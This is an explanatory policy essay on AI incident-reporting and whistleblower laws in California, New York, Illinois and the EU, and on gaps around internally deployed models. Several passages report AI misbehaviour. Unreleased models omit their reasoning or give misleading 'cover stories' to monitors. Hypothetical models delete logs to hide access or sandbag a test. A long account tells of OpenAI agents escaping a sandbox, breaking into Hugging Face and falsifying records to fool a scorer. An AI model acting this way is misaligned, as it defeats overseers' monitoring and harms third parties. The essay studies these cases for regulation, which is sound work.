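# AI lab incident reporting and whistleblower channels as hedges for research-led AI progress

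## What outsiders can see of AI developed inside a lab

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. People in the field call these companies labs and their most advanced systems frontier models. Since 2025, several American states have passed laws that require labs to report dangerous events to the government, and some also protect employees who raise an alarm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York and Illinois have similar laws. All of these laws respond to the fact that the people who know most about a dangerous model work for the company that built it.

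Outsiders have the most difficulty seeing what a lab is doing before it releases a model, because most safety rules take effect only at release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares SB 53, New York's law, the European Union's AI Act and a proposed federal bill as they stood in January 2026. It traces the gaps it finds to ordinary product law, which assumes that the risk to others begins when a company sells what it has developed. Under the federal bill, a developer that never released its model would face no enforcement, whatever the model could do. SB 53 covers internal use (a developer's use of its own model, released or not, for research, coding, testing or other work), but it leaves key terms undefined and gives the state no independent way to check what a company tells it. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site,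 and drug companies must submit their trial plans to the regulator before testing begins.

Labs can use a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 running inside the company for six months before the public could use it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Both examples date from a time when models did little of the labs' own work. By January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was saying that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's code.

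Outsiders learn about a model on the market from user complaints, academic testing, news reports and competitors' analysis. They have none of these sources for a model used only inside a lab. A regulator cannot be sure that such a model exists, so it cannot know what to ask about. Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem, because regulators need information to oversee the model but could compel its disclosure only through oversight.

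### Two pictures of AI progress

How much this matters depends on where AI's largest effects will come from, and on that informed people disagree deeply.

Research-led progress means that AI transforms the world mainly by speeding up AI research inside a few developers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, described a version of this in 2025, called a "software intelligence explosion". AI systems take over the work of AI researchers and find better algorithms. These let the same chips run more artificial researchers, or cleverer ones, who find further improvements. But good ideas also get harder to find. Progress therefore accelerates, even without new chips, if doubling the total research effort spent so far more than doubles the software's efficiency, and slows down if it less than doubles it. Eth and Davidson thought the historical record made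 acceleration plausible. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, also expects a dramatic speed-up once AI fully automates AI research. The labs are trying to reach that point, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028".

Diffusion-led progress means that AI transforms the world mainly through gradual adoption by many firms, agencies and people. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the economic case for it in a 2025 Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. American labour productivity has grown by about 1.9 percent a year since 1988, and they attribute only a fifth of that to public and private R&D. They expect AI developers to earn most of their revenue by automating ordinary labour, because far more money is spent on it than on R&D. They also doubt the software loop, because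 researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Any value below 1 means that more of one input cannot make up indefinitely for a shortage of the other. A similar value in AI research would stall the loop before software became ten times more efficient. Erdil and Barnett concede that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, and much of the disagreement with Forethought depends on that value.

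The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view by a different argument. In their guide to their 2025 essay, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that benefits and harms arise when people use AI, and that a new capability affects society only after a long process involving products, habits, organisations and laws. Faster progress in the lab does little to shorten that process. They do not expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles that matter lie outside the system and better technical design cannot remove them. How well a new model performs is therefore not evidence for or against their view.

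Epoch AI expects the effects of AI to be "diffuse and salient", with waves of automation displacing workers, on a scale that most people notice, long before AI remakes science or the economy. In that case, the public would have warning without whistleblowers. If progress is instead research-led, the decisive events could happen on a company's own servers, in systems that no customers use, and outsiders might see little until late. Measurements of how much AI is speeding up research are still disputed.

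### Why the unreleased model can be stronger and less restricted

A lab's newest model is usually its best, and the lab has it before anyone else does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, adds reasons why a company might deliberately let the gap between its internal and public models widen. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a model that can do their work may be worth more used internally than sold. Releasing it also gives competitors a tool. A company that expects most of the gains to go to whoever reaches human-level AI first has good reason to keep its best system to itself.

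Restrictions are weaker inside the lab partly because developers add many safeguards late in the process. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, place filters around it and limit what users can do with it. Employees can start using the model before this work is done. Labs also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, because refusals get in the way of research. Safeguards often make a model somewhat less capable, so labs are continually tempted to do without them among trusted colleagues.

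Permissions also differ: customers reach a model through a metered and logged interface, while an internal system may be able to read the company's code, change some of it, start training runs and direct other AI systems, as Kwon and Casper describe. In the extreme case that Stix and colleagues consider, it could alter the training of its own successor or the tools meant to monitor it. They acknowledged that parts of this were speculative. In April 2025 outsiders had almost no evidence about how labs ran their own models, which was a central concern of the study.

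In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing, some running on an unreleased model, broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on November 24, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and have found them difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Monitors have long relied on reading the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts. The sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes omit this reasoning or replace it with a misleading "cover story."

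Many employees no longer believe that such models can be released safely. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating a middle option, which is to use future frontier models only internally.

Outsiders can check only part of this account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Anyone with the training can read the proof and check the claim about capability, but the claim about control rests on anonymous employees' descriptions of tests that nobody outside the company has seen.

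In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson said that Anthropic's responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of its models, and that the company had delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security and might slow down or hold back again even at a cost to itself. Neither spokesperson disputed that the gap exists. OpenAI's reply concerned the pace of release, and if the company releases a model later without changing how it uses the model internally, it will be the only one able to see the model for longer.

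### Hedges and near-misses

A legislator who accepts all this still does not know which picture of progress is right. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and colleagues (2026) write that acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence in the meantime.

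That makes incident reporting a candidate for a hedge, meaning a policy worth having under either picture of progress when nobody knows which is right. A compulsory year-long halt before every new training run would be a poor hedge. It might be invaluable if research is about to accelerate inside the labs, but it would mostly delay useful products if AI's effects arrive slowly through ordinary use. A duty to tell the government about dangerous events is much less burdensome, so it needs a smaller benefit to be worthwhile if the danger turns out to be modest.

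The strongest evidence that such a policy can appeal to both camps is a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The *AI 2027* forecasters and the two proponents of "normal technology" wrote it in November 2025. They still disagreed about whether automated research would produce an explosion of capability or run into a shortage of real-world data. But they agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, that whistleblower protections should be stronger, and that companies should quickly release information about safety incidents to the public. They called such openness "broadly beneficial in a variety of worldviews". Their agreement is on a principle, though, and a particular statute can fall well short of it if a definition is too narrow or the agency has nobody to read the reports.

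Much of the information worth having concerns near-misses, which are events that showed a real danger but caused little or no harm. For example, a driver who nods off, drifts across the centre line and wakes before another car comes has hurt nobody but has learned something important about driving at that hour. A model that gets out of its test environment and damages nothing is also a near-miss. These events are valuable to know about because they come before a disaster, but a lab can easily keep them quiet when there is no victim to complain.

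### From an event to a response

For an event inside a lab to change anything outside, someone has to notice it, recognise it as serious and report it. The recipient then has to understand the report, and someone has to be able to act on it.

Incidents are harder to notice when AI systems write code faster than people can review it, or when the reasoning the systems leave behind is misleading. The sheer number of incidents also makes it hard to recognize the few that reveal something new about a model. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, September 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were working through a caseload of that size. A company that reports an incident risks its reputation, and an employee who reports one risks their job, for a benefit that goes mostly to other people.

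The last two steps, understanding a report and acting on it, lie with the government. As Singer and colleagues note, the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, so an agency may receive an accurate report and not understand it. It may also understand the report but have no power to act on it. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) write that "information is only as valuable as the actions it informs". They warn that if reports sit in a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit.

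A serious event leads to a response only if every step succeeds, so weaknesses at different steps compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps works 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. Then only about a third of serious events lead to any response (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), and making one step perfect raises that to just 41 percent. An excellent whistleblower law can therefore achieve little if the office that receives the reports has no engineers to assess them.

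Three channels carry information along this chain. A developer must send the government an incident report after an event that the law defines as serious. A regular report arrives on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and describes the risks the developer sees in its internal use of its models. An employee disclosure comes from a staff member who chooses to speak, and only this channel can reveal what the company has failed to recognise or would prefer to keep to itself.

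## Which events the law requires AI developers to report

An incident report reaches the government only when an event meets the law's definition of a reportable incident, known as the reporting trigger. California's trigger matters most because its law, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is the only one of the three state laws already in force, and because New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same definition. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law-firm note, traces SB 53 to SB 1047, a stricter bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

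### Who must report

Every "frontier developer" has a duty to report. The enacted text, as reproduced by the bill-tracking service GovBuddy, defines the term as anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. The count of computing operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer can cross the threshold of 10^26 operations by improving an older model. The duty applies whether or not the model is on sale. The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its release, and a report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

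A frontier developer with less than $500 million in yearly revenue has the same duty to report as a large one, but only large frontier developers can be fined. A well-funded start-up with few sales could therefore train a frontier model, have a reportable incident and not report it, without risking a fine under the act. CalMatters' *SB 53*, a record of the bill's drafts, shows that an earlier version described the reporting system as one for large developers and directed reports to the Attorney General. The final version extended the system to all frontier developers and made Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the recipient. Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

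A literal reading of the act leaves a gap early in a model's training. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a model misbehaves before its training reaches that total, the company can argue that the incident did not involve a frontier model. The act encourages reports about models below the threshold but does not require them.

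### Incidents that count only after harm

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or injury. The third kind is catastrophic harm, which means many casualties or very large property damage. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer, is the only kind that can require a report before any harm has occurred.

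Weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has the model. Developers must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes to them or theft of them only if the incident results in death or bodily injury. This condition suits theft poorly because harm from a stolen model would usually come later and be caused by people the developer cannot observe. The developer would know it had to report only if it learned both that someone had been injured and that the theft had led to the injury. The act's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition that also includes theft that damages property, but this definition only helps determine which employees the act protects, not what a company must report.

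Developers must report a loss of control over a frontier model if it causes death or bodily injury. One minor injury is enough. The act does not define loss of control, and this clause leaves out the escapes that would be most useful to hear about early. For example, it requires no report if an agent gets out of its test environment, copies itself to an outside server and runs there for a week without hurting anyone.

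The clause on catastrophic harm covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
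- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from information already publicly available in similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. Since $1 billion in damage is enough, a destructive cyberattack could qualify without injuring anyone.

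The wording leaves some doubt about how large the actual harm has to be. Suppose a model helps someone release a pathogen that could have killed thousands, and three people die. The risk was catastrophic under the statute and led to harm, but the harm was far below the threshold. A developer could argue that the clause covers only harm that meets the threshold, while a regulator could answer that any harm from such a release is enough.

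### Deception of the developer

The deception clause applies to a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. An agent that tricks a customer, or breaks into another company with a stolen password, does not meet this condition unless it also deceives its own developer. The deception must also be meant to subvert controls or monitoring. A model that falsely reports that its code passed every test has deceived the developer, but perhaps only to get a better score. An agent that openly switches off a monitoring program has subverted a control, but possibly without deceiving anyone.

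The act does not define "deceptive techniques", so it is unclear whether a model has to mislead its developer on purpose, and how anyone would establish intent. It is also unclear whether the term covers a model that leaves out the written reasoning monitors rely on, as insiders told Axios some unreleased models do.

The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Labs build tests that tempt a model to lie or to disable its oversight, to see whether it will. Without this exemption, every test that provoked such behaviour could lead to a report, and a lab could reduce its reports by testing less. The exemption covers only tests meant to provoke this kind of deception, so the clause can still apply if a model deceives its developer during a test of programming or chemistry.

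Finally, the model must act "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This condition is the hardest to apply because the act does not specify a baseline for the increase. A developer might compare the risk with its own earlier estimate or with the risk from a similar model that does not deceive. If a lab already believes that its model sometimes evades monitoring, it can treat the next case as confirming its earlier estimate rather than showing an increase. On that reading, the duty to report would weaken as deception became more common. If the lab instead used a model that does not deceive as the baseline, the same event could be reportable.

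The increase must also concern a catastrophic risk as the act defines it, with a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A deceptive model is clearly relevant, because evading the developer's control is one of the three forms of risk the definition lists. But someone still has to explain how hiding a particular action makes a disaster of that size materially more likely. The developer judges this first, and it has both the most evidence and the most to lose if the answer is yes.

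### Deadlines, contents and penalties

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

SB 53's 24-hour rule offers less protection than it seems to, because it applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If thieves stole a model's weights and announced that they would use the model to attack a hospital's systems that night, patients would be in imminent danger. But the theft would not yet have injured anyone, so it would not be a critical safety incident. Most developers would surely call the police anyway, but the 24-hour rule would not require them to.

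The codified reporting section, as the legal database Counsel Stack publishes it, lists four items for a report:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies
- a short and plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A developer could fit all of this on one page. The list does not include logs, an analysis of the cause or a plan to prevent a repeat. If the developer learns more later, it may amend its report but does not have to.

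Reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Cal OES or the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are so few frontier developers, any summary detailed enough to be informative may also reveal which company it concerns.

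A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The same maximum applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for the leading labs it is a much smaller share. A large lab might worry more about a public lawsuit over a concealed incident than about the fine.

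### New York and Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. New York arrived at a similar definition after first passing a broader one. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the state's legislature first passed covered known cases of critical harm and incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

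The amending bill published by the New York State Senate repealed and replaced that version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, found that the amendment aligned several key definitions with California's. According to a summary by the risk-management publisher IRMI, the new maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has the same maximums.

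| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of incident | Four kinds; only deception of the developer can count before harm | Closely aligned with California's | Nearly identical to California's |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
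| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of ordinary reports | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, gives the Illinois starting date, although some of that state's duties begin only in 2028.

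The New York and Illinois deadlines differ from California's in both length and starting point. Engineers may find within an hour that a model hid something from its monitors, then argue for weeks about whether this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. In California, a developer could claim that it did not discover a critical safety incident until the argument ended. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and New York has a similar rule. From January 2027, a lab subject to all three laws will need to prepare for the shorter deadline.

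Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model emerging among the states. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's regulatory studies centre, thinks the three laws may be deliberately coordinated. A shared definition of reportable events makes compliance easier, but it also reproduces any gap in California's law in the other two states. For example, neither California nor Illinois requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody is hurt.

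Illinois's audit requirement could eventually expose poor decisions about what to report. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks, the published documents in which they explain how they manage catastrophic risk. A framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor could examine whether the company followed its own procedure when it decided that an event did not qualify as one. California's legislature considered requiring audits from 2030 but removed the requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

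### The European Union's broader definition

The European Union requires reports of a wider range of harms. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and it doesn't have to involve 50 casualties.

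The details are in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show they comply with the Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from a Washington think tank, notes that the Code's deadlines depend on severity. A company that signs the Code has two days to send a first report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Code expressly counts theft of model weights as a cybersecurity breach, including when the model copies out its own weights.

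The EU's reporting duties may not cover a model that has not reached the market. The AI Act applies mainly to models that a company places on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. The Act's introductory recitals also indicate that using a model for purely internal processes does not count as placing it on the market if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. That exclusion might or might not cover a lab that uses an unreleased model to write the software behind its commercial products. California's SB 53 covers fewer kinds of event than the EU rules, but it more clearly covers unreleased models, which outsiders know least about. It requires developers to report qualifying incidents whether or not the model is for sale.

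### Four invented events

The following examples help show what SB 53's definition covers in practice. In each, a large frontier developer is using an unreleased frontier model in California.

**Someone steals the model's weights, and nobody is hurt.** The developer does not have to report the theft, because the weights clause covers theft only when it leads to injury. The other clauses do not apply, because no catastrophe has happened and the model has deceived no one. If the thieves later use the model to injure someone, the developer must report it only after discovering this. That could be months after the government might have helped to recover the weights or warn likely targets. The EU's Code would require a report within five days if the model were on the European market.

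**The model hides its actions from monitors during ordinary work.** Whether this is reportable depends on what the model was hiding. Suppose an engineer asks the model to fix a slow program, and it deletes log entries to hide from the monitoring system that it has given itself access to the computers that train its successor. It has deceived its developer to defeat monitoring, and nobody was testing it for deception. Secret access to a successor's training is also good evidence of a greater risk that the model will evade control, so the developer should report the event within 15 days. If the model had deleted the same entries to hide a crude shortcut in the program, the developer could more plausibly decide that the event did not materially increase catastrophic risk, and report nothing.

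**The model shows dangerous biological skill in a test.** The developer does not have to report this as an incident, even if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon, because nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived anyone. The result may still reach Cal OES in the regular confidential summary of risks from internal use, or the public in the report that must accompany a release. The answer could change if the model deliberately performed badly to hide its skill. The exemption for evaluations would not apply, because the model would have deceived its developer in a test designed to measure biological skill rather than to provoke deception. The developer would then have to consider whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

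**The model doubles the pace of the lab's research.** The developer has no incident to report, because none of the four kinds covers a model that works as intended, however much it speeds up AI development. But if progress is research-led, this could be the most consequential of the four events, since it might be the start of the acceleration that Eth and Davidson describe. Singer and colleagues list the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research among the challenges California still has to address.

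Therefore, only the hidden actions might require an incident report, and only if the developer interprets the deception clause as covering them.

### How narrow the trigger should be

There are good reasons not to require a report every time something goes wrong. The labs already handle tens of thousands of security incidents. If a state agency received 20,000 reports a year and an analyst spent two hours on each, the work would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 people working full time, before any investigation began. An agency with fewer people would have to skim and could easily miss the few important reports. Companies also have less reason to write carefully if they doubt that anyone will read their reports.

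Reporting also burdens developers. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, listed the RAISE Act among the ten worst state AI policies and complained more generally about paperwork and unclear reporting requirements in AI laws. The report is short, so most of the work is deciding whether an event qualifies. That weakens the argument for SB 53's definition. A rule that covered every confirmed theft of frontier model weights would produce more reports than the current one, but a lawyer could apply it in minutes. Deciding whether a deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" may take weeks and require the lab's best safety researchers.

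Incident reports could also expose trade secrets. An honest account of how a model evaded its monitors also describes the monitors, and a state database of such accounts would attract competitors and spies. SB 53 addresses part of this concern by keeping incident reports out of public records, but someone could still steal them by breaking into the agency's systems.

A legislature might also start with a narrow rule and widen it with experience. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules. But SB 53 makes little provision for revising what triggers a report. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The definition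 of a critical safety incident is not on that list. New York and Illinois instead require yearly reports that include any recommended changes to their acts as a whole.

Reports required under a trigger this narrow could help reveal the cause of a disaster, but they would come too late to serve as a warning. Critics somewhat overstate the problem when they object that the government would learn only what everyone already knew. Officials would know about an attack that killed more than 50 people without a report from the developer, but they might not know what caused it. If a cyberattack did $1 billion in damage, the developer might be the only one able to tell investigators that its model had carried out the attack. That information would help officials respond and prevent another attack.

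Events in 2026 have strengthened the objection. California said that the July breach of Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). New York's abandoned definition shows that a legislature can write a broader trigger without including every software fault. Its test of "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk could have required a developer to report stolen weights before anyone used them to cause harm.

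Under current law, early warning from mandatory incident reports depends almost entirely on the deception clause. If a company decides that its model's deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk, SB 53 does not require it to report the deception to Cal OES or to give the agency a list of the events it ruled out.

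## The Hugging Face breach as a test of the reporting rules

In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Most of the attack came from agents running on a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never planned to release. Rules that apply only after release would not have covered that model, so the breach is a good test of SB 53, which also covers internal use.

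### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI had signs of trouble two months before the public did. On May 12, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August, an agent in a training run left a note in a shared internal system asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but others found such notes and added their own, turning the system into an improvised message board. By May 26, some agents were using the internet without permission. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the internet access.

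A security tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that OpenAI ran with some safeguards switched off, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the agents overloaded the shared system, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, told the software's maker about the flaw and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The leaders handling the response did not realise that the agents were communicating with one another or understand why this mattered, although colleagues had seen the message board in May and again in June.

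The agents were back on the internet by July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used a new message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

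Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and announced it on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know whose model it was dealing with. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

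Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to agents that had broken into parts of the company's network. On July 20, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. OpenAI announced its role in the breach on July 21.

### Did SB 53 require a report?

The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI had to report it only if it met the clause on models that deceive their developer. Arnold and Llerena, who work on AI law at the research organisation LawAI, examined that clause in July and found its application "far from clear".

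They could say only that the agents may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, but they might simply have been using every available means to solve the task, and it was not clear from public reports whether they had tried to hide what they did. In August, Wijk and colleagues supplied much of the missing evidence. Agents had researched how to falsify or delete records of their own work, and about 7 percent of the transcripts investigators examined contained falsified entries, all small in scale.

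The clause also requires that the deception subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test does not subvert its controls, and the state could answer that OpenAI relies on the same records to monitor its agents. The state's argument looks stronger, because a false record misleads everyone who later uses it, whatever the agent's motive. The clause does not cover the harmless-sounding description that one agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, because that description deceived Hugging Face rather than OpenAI, the developer.

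The act does not count deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. This exemption is narrower than the public broadcaster KQED suggested. Its *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But ExploitGym measures hacking skill, and Arnold and Llerena thought that OpenAI had arguably not designed it to elicit this deception. As far as they knew, the company had not expected an attack on a real business.

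They expected the last condition, that the event must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, to be the hardest to meet. Better autonomous hacking makes an agent's actions more consequential, they reasoned, but so do most improvements in AI, and a breach with little financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. OpenAI's later statements weaken this reasoning. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot" and accepts that today's models could cause loss-of-control incidents, and SB 53 lists evading a developer's control among its forms of catastrophic risk. But the post also gives a reason to doubt that the risk increased materially. In tests after the breach, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

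By the end of August, there was a good argument that OpenAI should have reported the breach, but much of the evidence for it came from an investigation that SB 53 does not require. Arnold and Llerena object that the clause requires a company to report only after it has established facts about deception and risk, even though reports are meant to uncover such facts.

It is also unclear when the 15-day reporting period would have begun. SB 53 does not specify whether a developer discovers an incident when one team sees it or when the people in charge understand it. The table below gives the deadline for each possible start date, assuming the event qualified. For comparison, it includes the 72-hour limit that will apply in New York and Illinois from 2027.

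| What OpenAI had found | Date | 15 days later | 72 hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team sees agents using a message board and the internet | About May 26 | June 10 | May 29 |
| Staff trace a security alert to agents in a hacking test | June 27 | July 12 | June 30 |
| Responders find that agents control an internal system | July 5 | July 20 | July 8 |
| Investigators link the agents to Hugging Face | July 20 | August 4 | July 23 |

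If the reporting period had started with the June alert, California's deadline would have fallen in the middle of the attack, while a 72-hour deadline would have fallen 11 days before it began. Even an early report would have helped only if someone at Cal OES had understood it and persuaded OpenAI to stop the test, because SB 53 does not let the agency order the company to stop.

### The state's answer

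On August 10, two California Assembly committees held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity, which they had scheduled before the breach became public. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told them that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of falsified records 16 days later.

A spokesperson for the agency later defended the limit, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require a report of every security breach at an AI developer. That describes the law fairly, and it would be a good defense if criminals had stolen OpenAI's customer list. But OpenAI's own unreleased model had escaped its control and attacked another company, which is much closer to the danger that SB 53 addresses.

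Even the California Assembly's briefing paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), leaves out SB 53's clause on deception, which might have applied to the breach. It describes the law as requiring reports of incidents that result in death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing, "It’s unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Such a narrow reporting trigger makes compliance hard to judge, because an agency that receives no reports cannot tell whether the labs have had no qualifying incidents or have decided that none of their incidents qualify. KQED pointed out that reporting an incident to Cal OES does not make it public, so OpenAI could have complied with the act without the public learning of the breach.

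### What came out afterwards, and who revealed it

Hugging Face revealed the breach of its systems but could not reveal who was responsible or what else the same agents had done. Outsiders depended mainly on OpenAI for that information, which it released over several months. OpenAI (2026) first described the attack on July 21 and added a week later that its models had also accessed four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It had found nothing else of comparable severity or scale. The August technical report described the warning signs in May and June. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

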